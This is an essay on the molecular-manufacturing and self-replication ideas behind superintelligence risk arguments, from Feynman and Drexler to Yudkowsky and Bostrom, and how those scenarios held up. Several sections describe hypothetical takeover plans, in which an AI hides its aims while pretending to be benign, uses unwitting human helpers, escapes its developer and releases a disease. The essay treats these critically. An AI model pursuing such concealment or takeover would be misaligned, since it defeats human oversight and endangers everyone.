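# The physical mechanisms in early superintelligence risk arguments and how they have held up

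## Molecular manufacturing, self-replication and protein machines explained

In writing on AI risk, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. Since the 1990s, some writers on the subject have argued that such a system could take control of the world away from people. Newcomers to the argument often object that the system is a program with no body. With an internet connection it can send messages, place orders and move money, but they ask how it could affect the physical world on a large scale, and keep doing so once people stopped cooperating.

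Much of the early writing on superintelligence risk relied on molecule-sized machines that build things atom by atom, proteins that a laboratory would make to order, or factories that make more factories. In each case, a small first step would have very large consequences because the first product would make the rest. These ideas came from an after-dinner talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, from molecular biology, and from two books by the engineer Eric Drexler, and hardly at all from AI research.

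### From Feynman's lecture to Drexler's assemblers

Richard Feynman gave the talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* on 29 December 1959, at a meeting of the American Physical Society at Caltech. The text, published in 1960, opens with calculations about how small writing can be. If the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* were shrunk 25,000 times, it would fit on the head of a pin, with about 1,000 atoms still available for each printed dot. At roughly 100 atoms per bit, all the world's books (Feynman guessed 24 million volumes) would fit in a speck of dust one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Feynman had good reason to think this estimate safe, since DNA already stores a bit in about 50 atoms. Nearly all later writing on the subject repeats this inference from what cells do to what physics allows.

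The lecture also sketched a way to build very small machines. An operator moves a set of levers, and mechanical hands at quarter scale copy the motion. Those hands build quarter-size tools and another set of hands a quarter of their own size. Six rounds shrink the tools by a factor of about 4,000, and if each round also multiplies the number of tools by ten, the result is a million tiny lathes. Even a billion of them would use less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman expected difficulties, because each round has to restore the precision lost in the last one and very small parts stick together. But he found nothing in the principles of physics against "maneuvering things atom by atom", so long as the arrangement was chemically stable. He said he was discussing what was possible in principle, and left the question of how to do it for later.

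Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists, and the nanotechnology initiative* notes that the scientific literature hardly mentioned Feynman's lecture until the 1980s, and that he never used the word "nanotechnology."

By then K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had proposed a different route to a similar goal. Where Feynman's hands start large and work down, Drexler wanted to start with molecules and build up. His 1981 paper proposed protein design as the first step. His 1986 book for general readers, *Engines of Creation* (since reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*), contrasts "bulk technology", which handles atoms in large groups to make anything from a flint axe to a silicon chip, with a coming "molecular technology" that would handle them individually. Engineers would first learn to design proteins, then use protein machines to build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or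 diamond. Some of these second-generation machines would be "assemblers", programmable devices that add a few atoms at a time to a workpiece and can build nearly any stable structure, including more assemblers. Drexler set limits on what assemblers could build, though critics have often read the proposal as a promise to build anything. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines* only as a section heading, and that the book says outright that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

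*Engines* answers the obvious physical objections mostly by pointing to cells. Heat shakes molecular machines, but the machinery that copies DNA still works at ordinary temperatures and, because it also corrects errors, makes fewer than one mistake in 100 billion operations. Radiation damages them, but cells repair and replace damaged parts for years. These examples are a good answer to the claim that molecular machines cannot work at all, but weaker support for the particular machines Drexler had in mind, since every working example is a soft protein device in water and, as he granted, no cell makes diamond fibre. The book still concludes that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and predicts that they will sweep the world within ten to fifty years of 1986, or between 1996 and 2036.

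Six years later, Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) made the technical case. It grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised. The book starts with the physics, including how far heat and quantum effects blur a part's position, how often a bond forms in the wrong place, and how much energy moving parts waste. It then covers components such as bearings, gears and motors, then whole factories, and finally how these might be developed from existing laboratory capabilities. The factory, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, would turn a solution of small organic molecules into an object of about one kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. It would work in ten stages, with progressively larger machines joining larger pieces. Nobody has built one, and chemists have disputed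 whether anyone could.

### How this differs from chemistry, and from "nanotechnology"

Drexler used the term "molecular manufacturing" for building products with machines that place molecules or atoms in exact positions. A definition quoted in a 1999 Slashdot review of *Nanosystems* adds that the building happens through sequences of chemical reactions directed by nonbiological machinery.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules move about in a liquid or gas and collide at random. Chemists choose conditions that favor useful collisions, but they don't direct individual molecules. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares this to shaking a bag of wires and transistors and pulling out a working radio. Random assembly works more often than one would expect. For example, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) notes that the bacterial ribosome,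 which has about 55 protein parts and several RNA parts, will assemble itself in a test tube under the right conditions.

The council, which was reviewing the US government's nanotechnology programme, also explained that simple self-assembly is limited because it cannot correct errors, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If each join goes wrong once in 10,000 times, an object with 1,000 joins comes out perfect about nine times in ten, and an object with 100,000 joins about once in 22,000. It is also hard to direct a reaction at one particular atom. In *Engines*, Drexler gives the example of a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist who wants to replace a particular one of them will seldom succeed by stirring in a reagent.

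The proposed remedy is mechanosynthesis, which makes chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. In a later essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler describes it as guided chemistry, in which the reactions are ordinary and the machine only constrains where the molecules meet. He rejects the picture in popular accounts of tiny fingers that pluck single atoms.

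A nanofactory would be a machine that does this in bulk and can also make the parts for more nanofactories. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, from a group that grew out of work by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes one that might sit on a desktop and turn simple hydrocarbons, such as natural gas, into "diamondoid" products. The term causes a lot of confusion because chemists use it for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons found in petroleum, the smallest being adamantane, with ten carbon atoms. The Collaboration uses it for any stiff solid with a dense three-dimensional network of strong bonds, including diamond, silicon carbide, carbon nanotubes and sapphire. Laboratories already have diamondoids in the chemists' sense, but nobody knows how to make a gear from diamondoid in the Collaboration's sense.

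In Drexler's early writing, "nanotechnology" meant molecular manufacturing. In policy and commerce it came to mean almost any work at a very small scale, and Drexler says that others "hijacked" the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* puts the range at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and counts about $21.8 billion in federal research money from 2000 to 2016. A coating or a sunscreen particle can qualify, even though no molecular machine helped make it. Nanotechnology budgets and sales figures therefore don't measure progress towards a nanofactory.

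### Proteins, ribosomes and folding

Proteins are the working parts of living cells. Some are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. Others serve as struts, pumps or motors. Kinesin, for example, carries cargo along fibres inside cells, taking up to 200 steps a second. Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules of about ten to twenty-five atoms that link end to end. Cells use about twenty kinds. Insulin has 51 amino acids, and haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has 574 across four chains. These figures come from *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

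The ribosome makes the chains. A cell first copies a gene from DNA into a strand of RNA, and the ribosome moves along this strand three chemical letters at a time. Each triplet specifies one amino acid, which a small carrier molecule brings to the ribosome. The ribosome bonds it to the end of the chain and continues until it reaches a triplet that means "stop". The same ribosome makes a different protein when it reads a different RNA strand, so one can call it a programmable assembler. Drexler likens it to the machine tools of the 1950s that cut metal according to a punched paper tape.

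The likeness is limited because a ribosome handles only amino acids and joins them only in a line, while the machines of *Nanosystems* would be what the National Research Council calls "engineered ribosome-like systems" that place many kinds of building block in two or three dimensions. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use bone and wood to connect the two. Neither material is mainly protein, yet ribosomes make the enzymes that make them, so protein machinery can produce materials harder than itself. This doesn't establish whether it could also produce diamond parts in exact positions.

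A new protein chain is limp, but in water it folds up, usually into one particular shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Each of the forces holding the fold together is weak, at best about a tenth as strong as a bond in diamond by the supplement's estimate, and the number of conceivable folds is enormous. Protein structure prediction means working out the folded shape from the chain. Protein design is the reverse task of finding a chain that folds into a wanted shape or does a wanted job. Trying every chain is impossible, since a chain of 100 amino acids of twenty kinds can be arranged in about 10<sup>130</sup> ways. In 1986 the best programs could not predict the fold of a long natural protein. *Engines* argued that design might succeed anyway, because an engineer can stick to chains that fold predictably, while natural proteins only have to fold, whether or not people can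 easily predict how.

Proteins probably became a favourite first step in stories about AI because they offered a way to turn information into a physical object without new hardware. When Drexler wrote, machines could already make short stretches of DNA from a typed sequence, and living cells could make the protein it encoded. People didn't know which sequence to type, but that looks like the kind of problem that intelligence might solve.

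### Machines that copy themselves

A single molecular machine moves very little matter, so the proposals depend on self-replicators to produce large-scale effects. A self-replicator is any system that makes working copies of itself from materials around it.

In 1948, before the discovery of DNA's structure, the mathematician John von Neumann began lecturing on what a machine would need in order to build another like itself. Such a machine needs a complete plan of itself, and because the plan is part of the machine, it would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the plan in two ways. A builder follows the instructions on a tape and makes whatever they describe. A copier duplicates the tape without acting on its contents. A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine. The tape therefore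 has to describe the builder, the copier and the controller, but not itself. Biologists later found the same division of labour in cells, where ribosomes carry out the genetic instructions and separate enzymes copy them.

Drexler's replicator follows this pattern. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, it consists of an assembler, a tape of instructions, a reader that turns the tape into arm movements, and machinery to process raw chemicals and energy. According to the passage, "Assemblers will not replicate by themselves". Living things cannot replicate by themselves either. A bacterium can double in about twenty minutes, but only in a warm broth that supplies what it needs. Algae need much less, and the supplement calls them solar-powered, self-replicating factories that can double in less than a day.

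Self-replicating machines can also be large. In 1980 a NASA summer study described a factory on the Moon that would mine the soil and build a second factory. The difficulty with such designs is closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a factory can supply without outside help. A factory that makes everything except its computer chips can grow only as fast as someone ships it chips. With full closure, growth compounds, which explains both the hopes for such machines and the "grey goo" fear that runaway replicators would consume the living world.

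### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about these machines go wrong most often when an answer to one question passes for an answer to another. Four are worth separating:

- Possibility: do the laws of physics allow the thing?
- Path: does anyone know a series of steps from present tools to the thing?
- Speed: how fast could someone travel that path?
- Need: does the argument that cites the thing still work without it?

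Powered flight shows that knowing something is possible can reveal little about the path to it and nothing about the speed of progress. Birds showed that flight was possible, yet people spent centuries on flapping wings that never lifted them. Around 1800 George Cayley worked out that a fixed wing could provide the lift and a separate device the thrust. This was the right plan, but no engine was light enough for it. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, and by 1919 an aeroplane had crossed the Atlantic nonstop.

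People most easily forget to ask whether a prediction depends on the mechanism it names. Someone in 1850 could have predicted that travellers would one day cross the Atlantic in under a week, and named flying machines as the means. A sceptic could have correctly criticised every known design for a flying machine, but the prediction would still have come true, because steamships were making the crossing in that time by the 1880s.

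The literature on molecular machines has the same gaps. Feynman said he was discussing only what was possible. Drexler's two books argue at length that molecular manufacturing is possible and sketch a path to it, but the ten to fifty years in *Engines* was a guess. A 1991 chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, concedes that nobody can calculate a timetable from the laws of nature. It gives the example of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computer, which was sound in theory but needed parts more precise than workshops could then make. The National Research Council distinguished possibility from path in 2006, when it reviewed the designs in *Nanosystems* and wrote that a calculation that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". It placed Drexler's work in the tradition of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published the theory of space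 rockets in 1903, more than half a century before the first satellite reached orbit.

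## How the proposed mechanisms changed from 1986 to 2026

For roughly fifteen years after *Engines of Creation*, most people who wrote about both AI and molecular manufacturing feared the manufacturing more. They discussed AI because it would speed up the engineering, or because it might save people from the results. The scenario most readers know today, in which a hostile superintelligence invents nanotechnology to take over, took shape in the 2000s, and its physical details have kept changing since.

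### 1986 to 2002: nanotechnology as the main danger

In the chapter of *Engines* on thinking machines, Drexler described automated engineering systems that would help design assemblers, which would then build computers that run far faster than a brain. He expected the combination to push many fields to the limits of natural law within a short time. The physical harm in the book comes mostly from replicators. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he warned that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He qualified this with "at least if we make no preparation", and much of the book is about preparing. He also worried about machines that surpass people, but he blamed his worst cases mainly on careless engineers and governments with a lead in the technology.

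Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worked out the part about governments in 1997. His paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and that self-replicating factories would end it. A country with such factories could keep doubling its arsenal at very low cost, so rivals of about equal strength would each feel pressure to start building first and, later, to strike first. The argument depends only on cheap production that compounds, and Gubrud saw that assemblers were just one way to get it. He wrote that "any military production system fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence" would have the same effect.

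Gubrud was also more cautious about speed than most later writers. He wrote that nobody was close to an assembler and that it would be foolish to expect a small team to build one soon. He thought a serious programme would cost billions of dollars, several countries would probably finish at about the same time, and nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack until the new systems were very refined. He had little interest in exotic weapons because he thought killing was easy and the hard part was doing it with impunity against a numerous and well-armed enemy.

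In a 1999 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected things to go much faster. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes the essay in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky noted that machines could already produce any DNA sequence, that people knew how to turn DNA into protein, and that atomic force probes could move single atoms. He thought the missing piece was information. If a time machine sent back 100 kilobytes of data, he thought, that would be enough to describe a protein that could make the first necessary device, and nanotechnology would follow "overnight". He remembered a projection that put atomic-scale manufacturing at around 2035, but set it aside because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope, which IBM had used to spell its name in xenon atoms. He believed that Drexler was now saying 2013, and his own guess was "no later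 than 2010".

This is already close to the later scenarios involving mail-order proteins, except that the missing information comes from the future instead of from a superintelligence. In 1999, however, Yudkowsky thought that people would almost certainly misuse nanotechnology on purpose, perhaps destroying the planet, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel's understanding is that this fear was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute set out to build AI and only later became known for warning against it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target date for an AI that would improve itself past human level, and called 2005 preferable. In early 2001, he wrote in the mailing-list message *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that nanotechnology had moved much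 faster than he expected.

*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a forum post written partly as a joke, attributes to him a 1999 forecast of a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, with a chance of human extinction above 70 percent. Readers disagree about whether the 70 percent was for extinction or only for the technology's arrival.

None of the dates held. The years 2010, 2013 and 2015 all passed without an assembler. In 1995 Drexler had been one of seven futurists who made thirty-year forecasts, and he expected complete assemblers by 2026, along with uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. Only the very broad window in *Engines*, which runs to 2036, is still open. (People also repeat a claim that in 1994 Drexler put advanced nanotechnology ten to twenty years away. It rests on someone else's paraphrase, and he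 may have been talking about something else.)

Garfinkel uses the 1999 guess as evidence that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel admits that he deliberately picked bad predictions and that it may be unfair to bring up one so old. Yudkowsky has asked people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That seems fair for the dates, but he kept the reasoning behind them, and went on arguing that existing tools can make nearly any protein, so the main thing missing is knowledge. The failed dates count against inferring that this knowledge will come soon, at least while people are the ones looking for it.

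A few years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom still treated nanotechnology and AI as separate threats. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It then listed ways this could happen suddenly, roughly in order of probability, though Bostrom offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against one. Nuclear war came second, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just ahead of an engineered disease.

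Bostrom ranked accidental grey goo only sixth. He pointed out that responsible engineers could make replicators depend on a rare chemical, keep them in sealed environments, or avoid self-replication. These precautions guard against accidents but don't stop a builder who wants the replicators to spread. That may be why free-living replicators faded from discussions of industrial safety but stayed in stories about hostile AI.

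In the entry on superintelligence, Bostrom imagines an AI that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He names no mechanism by which it would do this.

### 2006 to 2014: nanotechnology as the AI's first move

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter written for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a way for an AI to develop molecular manufacturing. In its example, an AI that has learned to design proteins orders some by mail and gets one person, who need not know what is going on, to combine them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which helps to build a better one, and so on. The AI reaches molecular manufacturing about a week after solving the protein folding problem.

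An AI that must wait for people to build things for it can act only at the speed of human industry, however fast it thinks. In the chapter, Yudkowsky uses the example mainly to argue that a fast-thinking AI would look for a faster way to build things, and that finding one might take only days. The argument for sudden takeover needs something like this, because otherwise people would have time to notice what is happening and respond.

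Yudkowsky was frank about how speculative the details were. He called the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and noted that a mind running a million times faster than a human's would have more than 19,000 years of thinking time in that week and might well find a better way. He suggested a few improvements, then added, "I don't know. I'm not that smart." This caveat also makes the scenario hard to refute. If a chemist finds a flaw in it, a defender can always reply that the flaw is in Yudkowsky's plan and that the AI would have a different one.

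Yudkowsky was bolder about the consequences. According to Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky suggested in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that once an AI had the relevant nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred billion billion) in not much more than a week. Garfinkel thought that such an extreme forecast needed very strong justification and that Yudkowsky hadn't given it.

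The forecast also lost its date. In the 1999 version, human engineers would build nanotechnology by a given date, so anyone could check the forecast once that date passed. In the 2006 version, nanotechnology follows superintelligence by a week or so, whenever that arrives. Slow progress in human laboratories doesn't directly contradict this later forecast, and nobody can test it until a superintelligence exists.

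By about 2013 Yudkowsky had a shorter version that he said he often used as an illustration. It kept the proteins and the successive stages, but the last stage now produced "diamondoid" nanotechnology. He added that what came next didn't really matter, because from a human point of view anything more advanced would be overkill.

Some readers who shared his worries thought the illustration did more harm than good. In the LessWrong forum discussion *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"), people debated whether to lead with molecular nanotechnology at all. One commenter complained that, by the promises in Drexler's writing from the 1980s, they should have started growing younger by now. Another answered that life is self-assembling nanotechnology, and predicted that people would have their own programmable molecular systems long before strong AI. Someone who collected short arguments about AI risk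 reprinted the 2006 scenario but warned that technology executives and machine-learning researchers would find it "very bizarre".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the scenario to many more readers and made the argument less dependent on it. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises the relevant chapter, in which Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if the AI's level substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The takeover has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Third, it makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be nice. Fourth, it carries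 out the plan in the open.

This outline doesn't require a particular technology. Bostrom reprinted Yudkowsky's mail-order nanotechnology scenario as one example, and also mentioned that an AI might hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets or hack into existing weapons. He thought these other routes might be needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own tools at the molecular scale.

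Listing more routes doesn't answer the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the guide, who criticised the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asked what would follow if an elephant and a mouse were the better comparison. His objection applies to all six superpowers. Yudkowsky at least tried to show, for one case in his 2006 scenario, how intelligence would turn into power.

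### "Diamondoid bacteria" and "covalently bonded" ones

The most quoted version comes from Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons why he expects AI to kill everyone. In point 2, he argues that a mind with enough cognitive power and a moderately good connection to the world "will not find it difficult" to become independent of human infrastructure. His example starts as it did in 2006, with mail-order proteins and an unwitting helper, and ends with solar-powered replicators that spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

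The 2006 scenario stopped at molecular manufacturing and left the rest to the reader. The simultaneous strike deals with the difficulty Gubrud had raised, since it leaves nobody to retaliate. Yudkowsky also sounds more certain. He calls this later scenario his "lower-bound model", meaning the least a superintelligence could do, and says existing analysis of nanotechnology is detailed enough to support it. He includes no equivalent of "I'm not that smart", although a lower bound similarly allows for a plan he hasn't thought of.

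He also claimed a success on protein folding. Critics used to ask, he wrote, how even a superintelligence could solve the problem without planet-sized computers, and "one hears less of this" since AlphaFold 2, the structure-prediction system that DeepMind presented in 2020. AlphaFold 2 is a reasonable answer to people who said that computers could never predict folds, but it is little evidence on whether an AI could design the machines in the scenario.

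"AGI Ruin" called the replicators "diamondoid bacteria". The blogger titotal concluded in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) that Yudkowsky had made up the phrase. A defender replied that he had made up only the name, and that other people had come up with the ideas of building with diamondoid, making tiny robots that way, and using bacteria as proof that such things are possible. The two accounts are largely compatible. Drexler had put the word "bacteria" in quotation marks for his replicators in 1986, and Yudkowsky was writing about diamondoid on LessWrong by about 2007, though not in a story about AI. The combination seems to have been new in 2022. titotal mainly objected that the phrase sounds like an established scientific term, so readers who look it up expect to find a research field and don't. titotal would have preferred something openly vague, such as "some sort of super-powerful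 nanofactory-like thing".

Yudkowsky soon changed the wording. Answering questions after a 2023 TED talk, he spoke of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology". (A covalent bond is a strong bond in which atoms share electrons.) He later explained that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people "panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways" for diamond. titotal answered that the new term was worse. Covalent bonds also hold together the molecules in ordinary bacteria, so the phrase doesn't distinguish the proposed machines from them. Yudkowsky presumably meant that such bonds would also do what weaker forces do in a cell, such as holding a folded protein in shape.

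Yudkowsky did explain why he revised this mechanism, and his reason was how readers react. He didn't concede that the lack of a route to diamond was a problem for the argument. But the revision changed the claim itself. "Diamondoid" referred to a particular family of materials with a particular unsolved step, and a critic could check how much progress had been made on that step. "Covalently bonded" covers a vast range of possible materials. The claim that some material in that range would work is more likely to be true than the claim about diamond, but much harder to check.

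### Nanotechnology as the pivotal act

"AGI Ruin" gives nanotechnology a second role, as a tool for preventing catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected five other developers to become able to destroy the world with AI within about two years of the first. The first developer therefore could not just build a safe AI and leave it idle, but would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one large act that stops others from building dangerous AI.

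His usual example was using nanomachines to find and "burn all GPUs", the chips on which most AI runs. He said he didn't advocate this, because finding every chip in the world would be needlessly complicated and an AI able to do it would be needlessly difficult to make safe. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would require.

Yudkowsky mainly uses nanotechnology in this argument to indicate how capable the safe AI has to be. When someone proposes a way to align an AI, or make it act as its developers intend, he asks whether the method would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs. Often, he says, either the system is clearly too weak to do that or the method clearly wouldn't control a system that strong. He also argues that developers can let an AI fail a million times at a safe task but not at building nanotechnology, so the AI would have to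 carry over both its abilities and its good behaviour from safer tasks to a dangerous one it had never practised.

Nanotechnology is harder to remove from this argument than from the takeover story. A hostile AI that needs ten years to gain control is still a disaster, but a friendly one that needs ten years to stop its rivals is too late on Yudkowsky's timetable, because he was thinking of other developers who would destroy the world in six months or three years. If molecular machines are slow to develop even with superintelligent help, the developer needs another equally fast way to stop its rivals. Yudkowsky holds that no weaker and safer one exists. His evidence is largely that people have looked for one and failed, which supports his claim but doesn't prove it.

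The plan also has a lot in common with the one from 1999. Then, too, Yudkowsky wanted a well-behaved superintelligence to arrive in time to stop other people from destroying the world. He expected them to do it with nanotechnology, but by 2022 he expected them to do it with AI and saw nanomachines as a way to prevent it.

### What replaced the nanomachines

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a long fictional story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control. An engineered disease weakens humanity, and robots gradually take over the work that people did. The story leaves out general atomically precise manufacturing. Yudkowsky and Soares defend that idea at length in their online supplement, but they say that the argument doesn't depend on it.

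The new scenario keeps much of the old one. The AI still prepares in secret and uses people who don't know what they are helping with. It still needs a way to make things without human cooperation, because otherwise it would lose its power supply and chips soon after it got rid of us. It still gets its first big advantage over people from biology, but it now uses biology as a weapon rather than as a way to build the first tiny factory. The new scenario no longer includes the diamond, the chain of ever better molecular machines, or the one-week timeline.

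The loss of the one-week timescale matters most for the argument. Replicating nanomachines could both remove the opposition and build whatever the AI wanted. A disease could only remove the opposition. Robots could do the building, but the first few million would have to be made in ordinary factories, with ordinary supply chains and a great many human workers. An AI that relies on disease and robots would therefore have to keep people cooperating, or at least not resisting, for much longer than an AI with a nanofactory would. However, the argument no longer depends on a machine that nobody knows how to build. Gubrud had suggested a similar substitution in 1997, when he wrote that fully automated production would upset the balance of power just as assemblers would.

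## The case that molecular machines show the least a superintelligence could do

Yudkowsky and Soares left nanomachines out of the main story in *If Anyone Builds It*, but they still think a superintelligence could probably build something at least as powerful. The book's online supplement argues this, drawing heavily on Drexler and Freitas. Living cells show that tiny, programmable, self-copying machines can exist. Cells are probably well short of what physics allows, because evolution is a limited designer and protein is a weak building material. Engineers can already calculate some of what better machines would do, although nobody can build them yet, so a superintelligence could do at least that much.

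This is a lower-bound argument, like Yudkowsky's in "AGI Ruin". Finding one person in a city who is two metres tall proves that the city's tallest person is at least that tall, even if someone taller turns up later. Similarly, showing that Drexler's machines are far from the best possible doesn't weaken the argument. But a lower bound needs a real example, and much of the disagreement is about whether a design on paper counts as one.

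### What cells prove

Feynman and Drexler pointed to cells as evidence that very small machines work, and the supplement adds examples that look a lot like human engineering. ATP synthase, which makes the molecule that cells use as fuel, has a rotor that turns like a water wheel as protons flow past it. Many bacteria swim with a flagellum, a long filament spun like a propeller by a rotary motor of over a million atoms.

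Even Richard Jones, a physicist who doubts that Drexler's designs are practical, wrote on Soft Machines, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, that biology proves machines can operate on single molecules. He added that cells follow quite different design principles from Drexler's machines, which are closer to ordinary mechanical engineering scaled down. Cells therefore prove that nanotechnology built on their own principles works, but Drexler's kind needs separate evidence.

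In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), Drexler breaks molecular manufacturing into a few operations, such as binding a reactive molecule, holding it in an exact place and repeating this in a programmed order. He notes that ribosomes do all of these things, but cautions that they work in a very different setting from a factory.

### Why evolution might have missed better machines

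According to the supplement, much better molecular machines could be possible even though evolution hasn't found them, because evolution searches slowly and cannot plan.

To show how slow it is, Yudkowsky and Soares take a new mutation that improves an organism's reproductive success by 3 percent, which is a large advantage for one mutation. It has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone instead of dying out by bad luck. In a population of 100,000, spreading takes about 768 generations. (They also give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but this looks like a slip. The formula that produces 768 gives about 921 for the larger population, and 2,763 fits an advantage of 1 percent.)

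Evolution's inability to plan matters more. Suppose a useful device needs five genes, each useless without the others and each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can hardly favour the combination, whereas an engineer can make all five parts at once. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx shows the effect of building without a plan. It runs from the brain down the neck, loops around a large artery near the heart and climbs back up, covering about fifteen feet. In fish the equivalent route was direct. As necks grew longer the nerve stretched with them, because rerouting it would have needed several changes at once, each useless on its own.

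A molecular arm that places atoms would have the same problem, since it does nothing useful until it is complete. That makes the absence of cells that build with diamond, after billions of years of evolution, only weak evidence against the idea, when it would otherwise count heavily.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the wheel, which he says evolution invented only three times, in ATP synthase and two kinds of flagellum, because a wheel and a bearing are useless without each other. The blogger bhauth thought this a poor example in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Animals don't have wheels because blood vessels can't turn forever and because rolling is no better than walking without smooth ground. Rotation is more common among molecules than Yudkowsky suggested. Several proteins that unwind, copy or repair DNA rotate as they work. Other proteins move back and forth, because parts that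 do so are generally smaller and easier to evolve.

bhauth had a more serious objection about diamond. Yudkowsky had asked why animals don't have diamond bones, and suggested that enzymes for making diamond might just require three things to go right at once, which evolution would rarely stumble on. bhauth replied that three mutations are not much compared with other things that have evolved, and that the real obstacle is chemical. Inside diamond every carbon atom has four bonds to other carbon atoms. When cells join carbon atoms they rely on helpful chemical groups nearby, and many of the other known ways to join them involve a temporary double bond. A carbon atom that already has three fixed bonds can't form a double bond. That leaves highly reactive intermediates, which enzymes cannot stabilise. Bone forms from ions that dissolve in water, so proteins can carry them around. A commenter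 who had asked why enzymes couldn't add carbon atoms one after another came to agree that it would be very hard, though they could still think of a few routes that might be possible.

If bhauth is right, evolution never produced diamond bones because the tools it had could not make them. This doesn't refute Drexler, who never proposed to grow diamond with enzymes in water. The plan in *Nanosystems* reaches diamond-like materials only at a late stage, inside machines that keep their interiors free of anything reactive. But the ribosome would be a less useful starting point, because someone would have to invent more intermediate machines to make up for what protein machines can't do with diamond.

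The supplement also argues that human engineers have beaten evolution on many measures. Aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. So evolution has left room for improvement. But aircraft and transistors come out of large factories with suppliers all over the world, and they don't copy themselves. The argument depends most on a factory a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can build another factory, and nothing people have made comes close to algae at this.

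### Why flesh is weaker than diamond

Yudkowsky has argued for more than fifteen years that proteins are weak because weak forces hold them in shape. Freitas and Merkle put the energy needed to break a bond between two carbon atoms, the kind found in diamond, at 0.556 attojoules, or about 335 kilojoules per mole (about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> bonds). The blogger titotal gives about 10 kilojoules per mole for a hydrogen bond and 0.4 to 4 for van der Waals forces, the faint attractions between neighbouring molecules. Forces of these kinds do much to keep a protein folded. They are some 30 to 800 times weaker than the bonds in diamond, which fits the supplement's estimate of at least ten times.

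According to the supplement, evolution uses weak forces because structures held together by them evolve more easily. A small change to a loosely folded protein often produces one that does nearly the same job, and occasionally one that does it better, while a small change to a tightly bonded structure is less likely to produce anything useful. If so, the softness of living things is a side effect of evolution, and a designer could avoid it.

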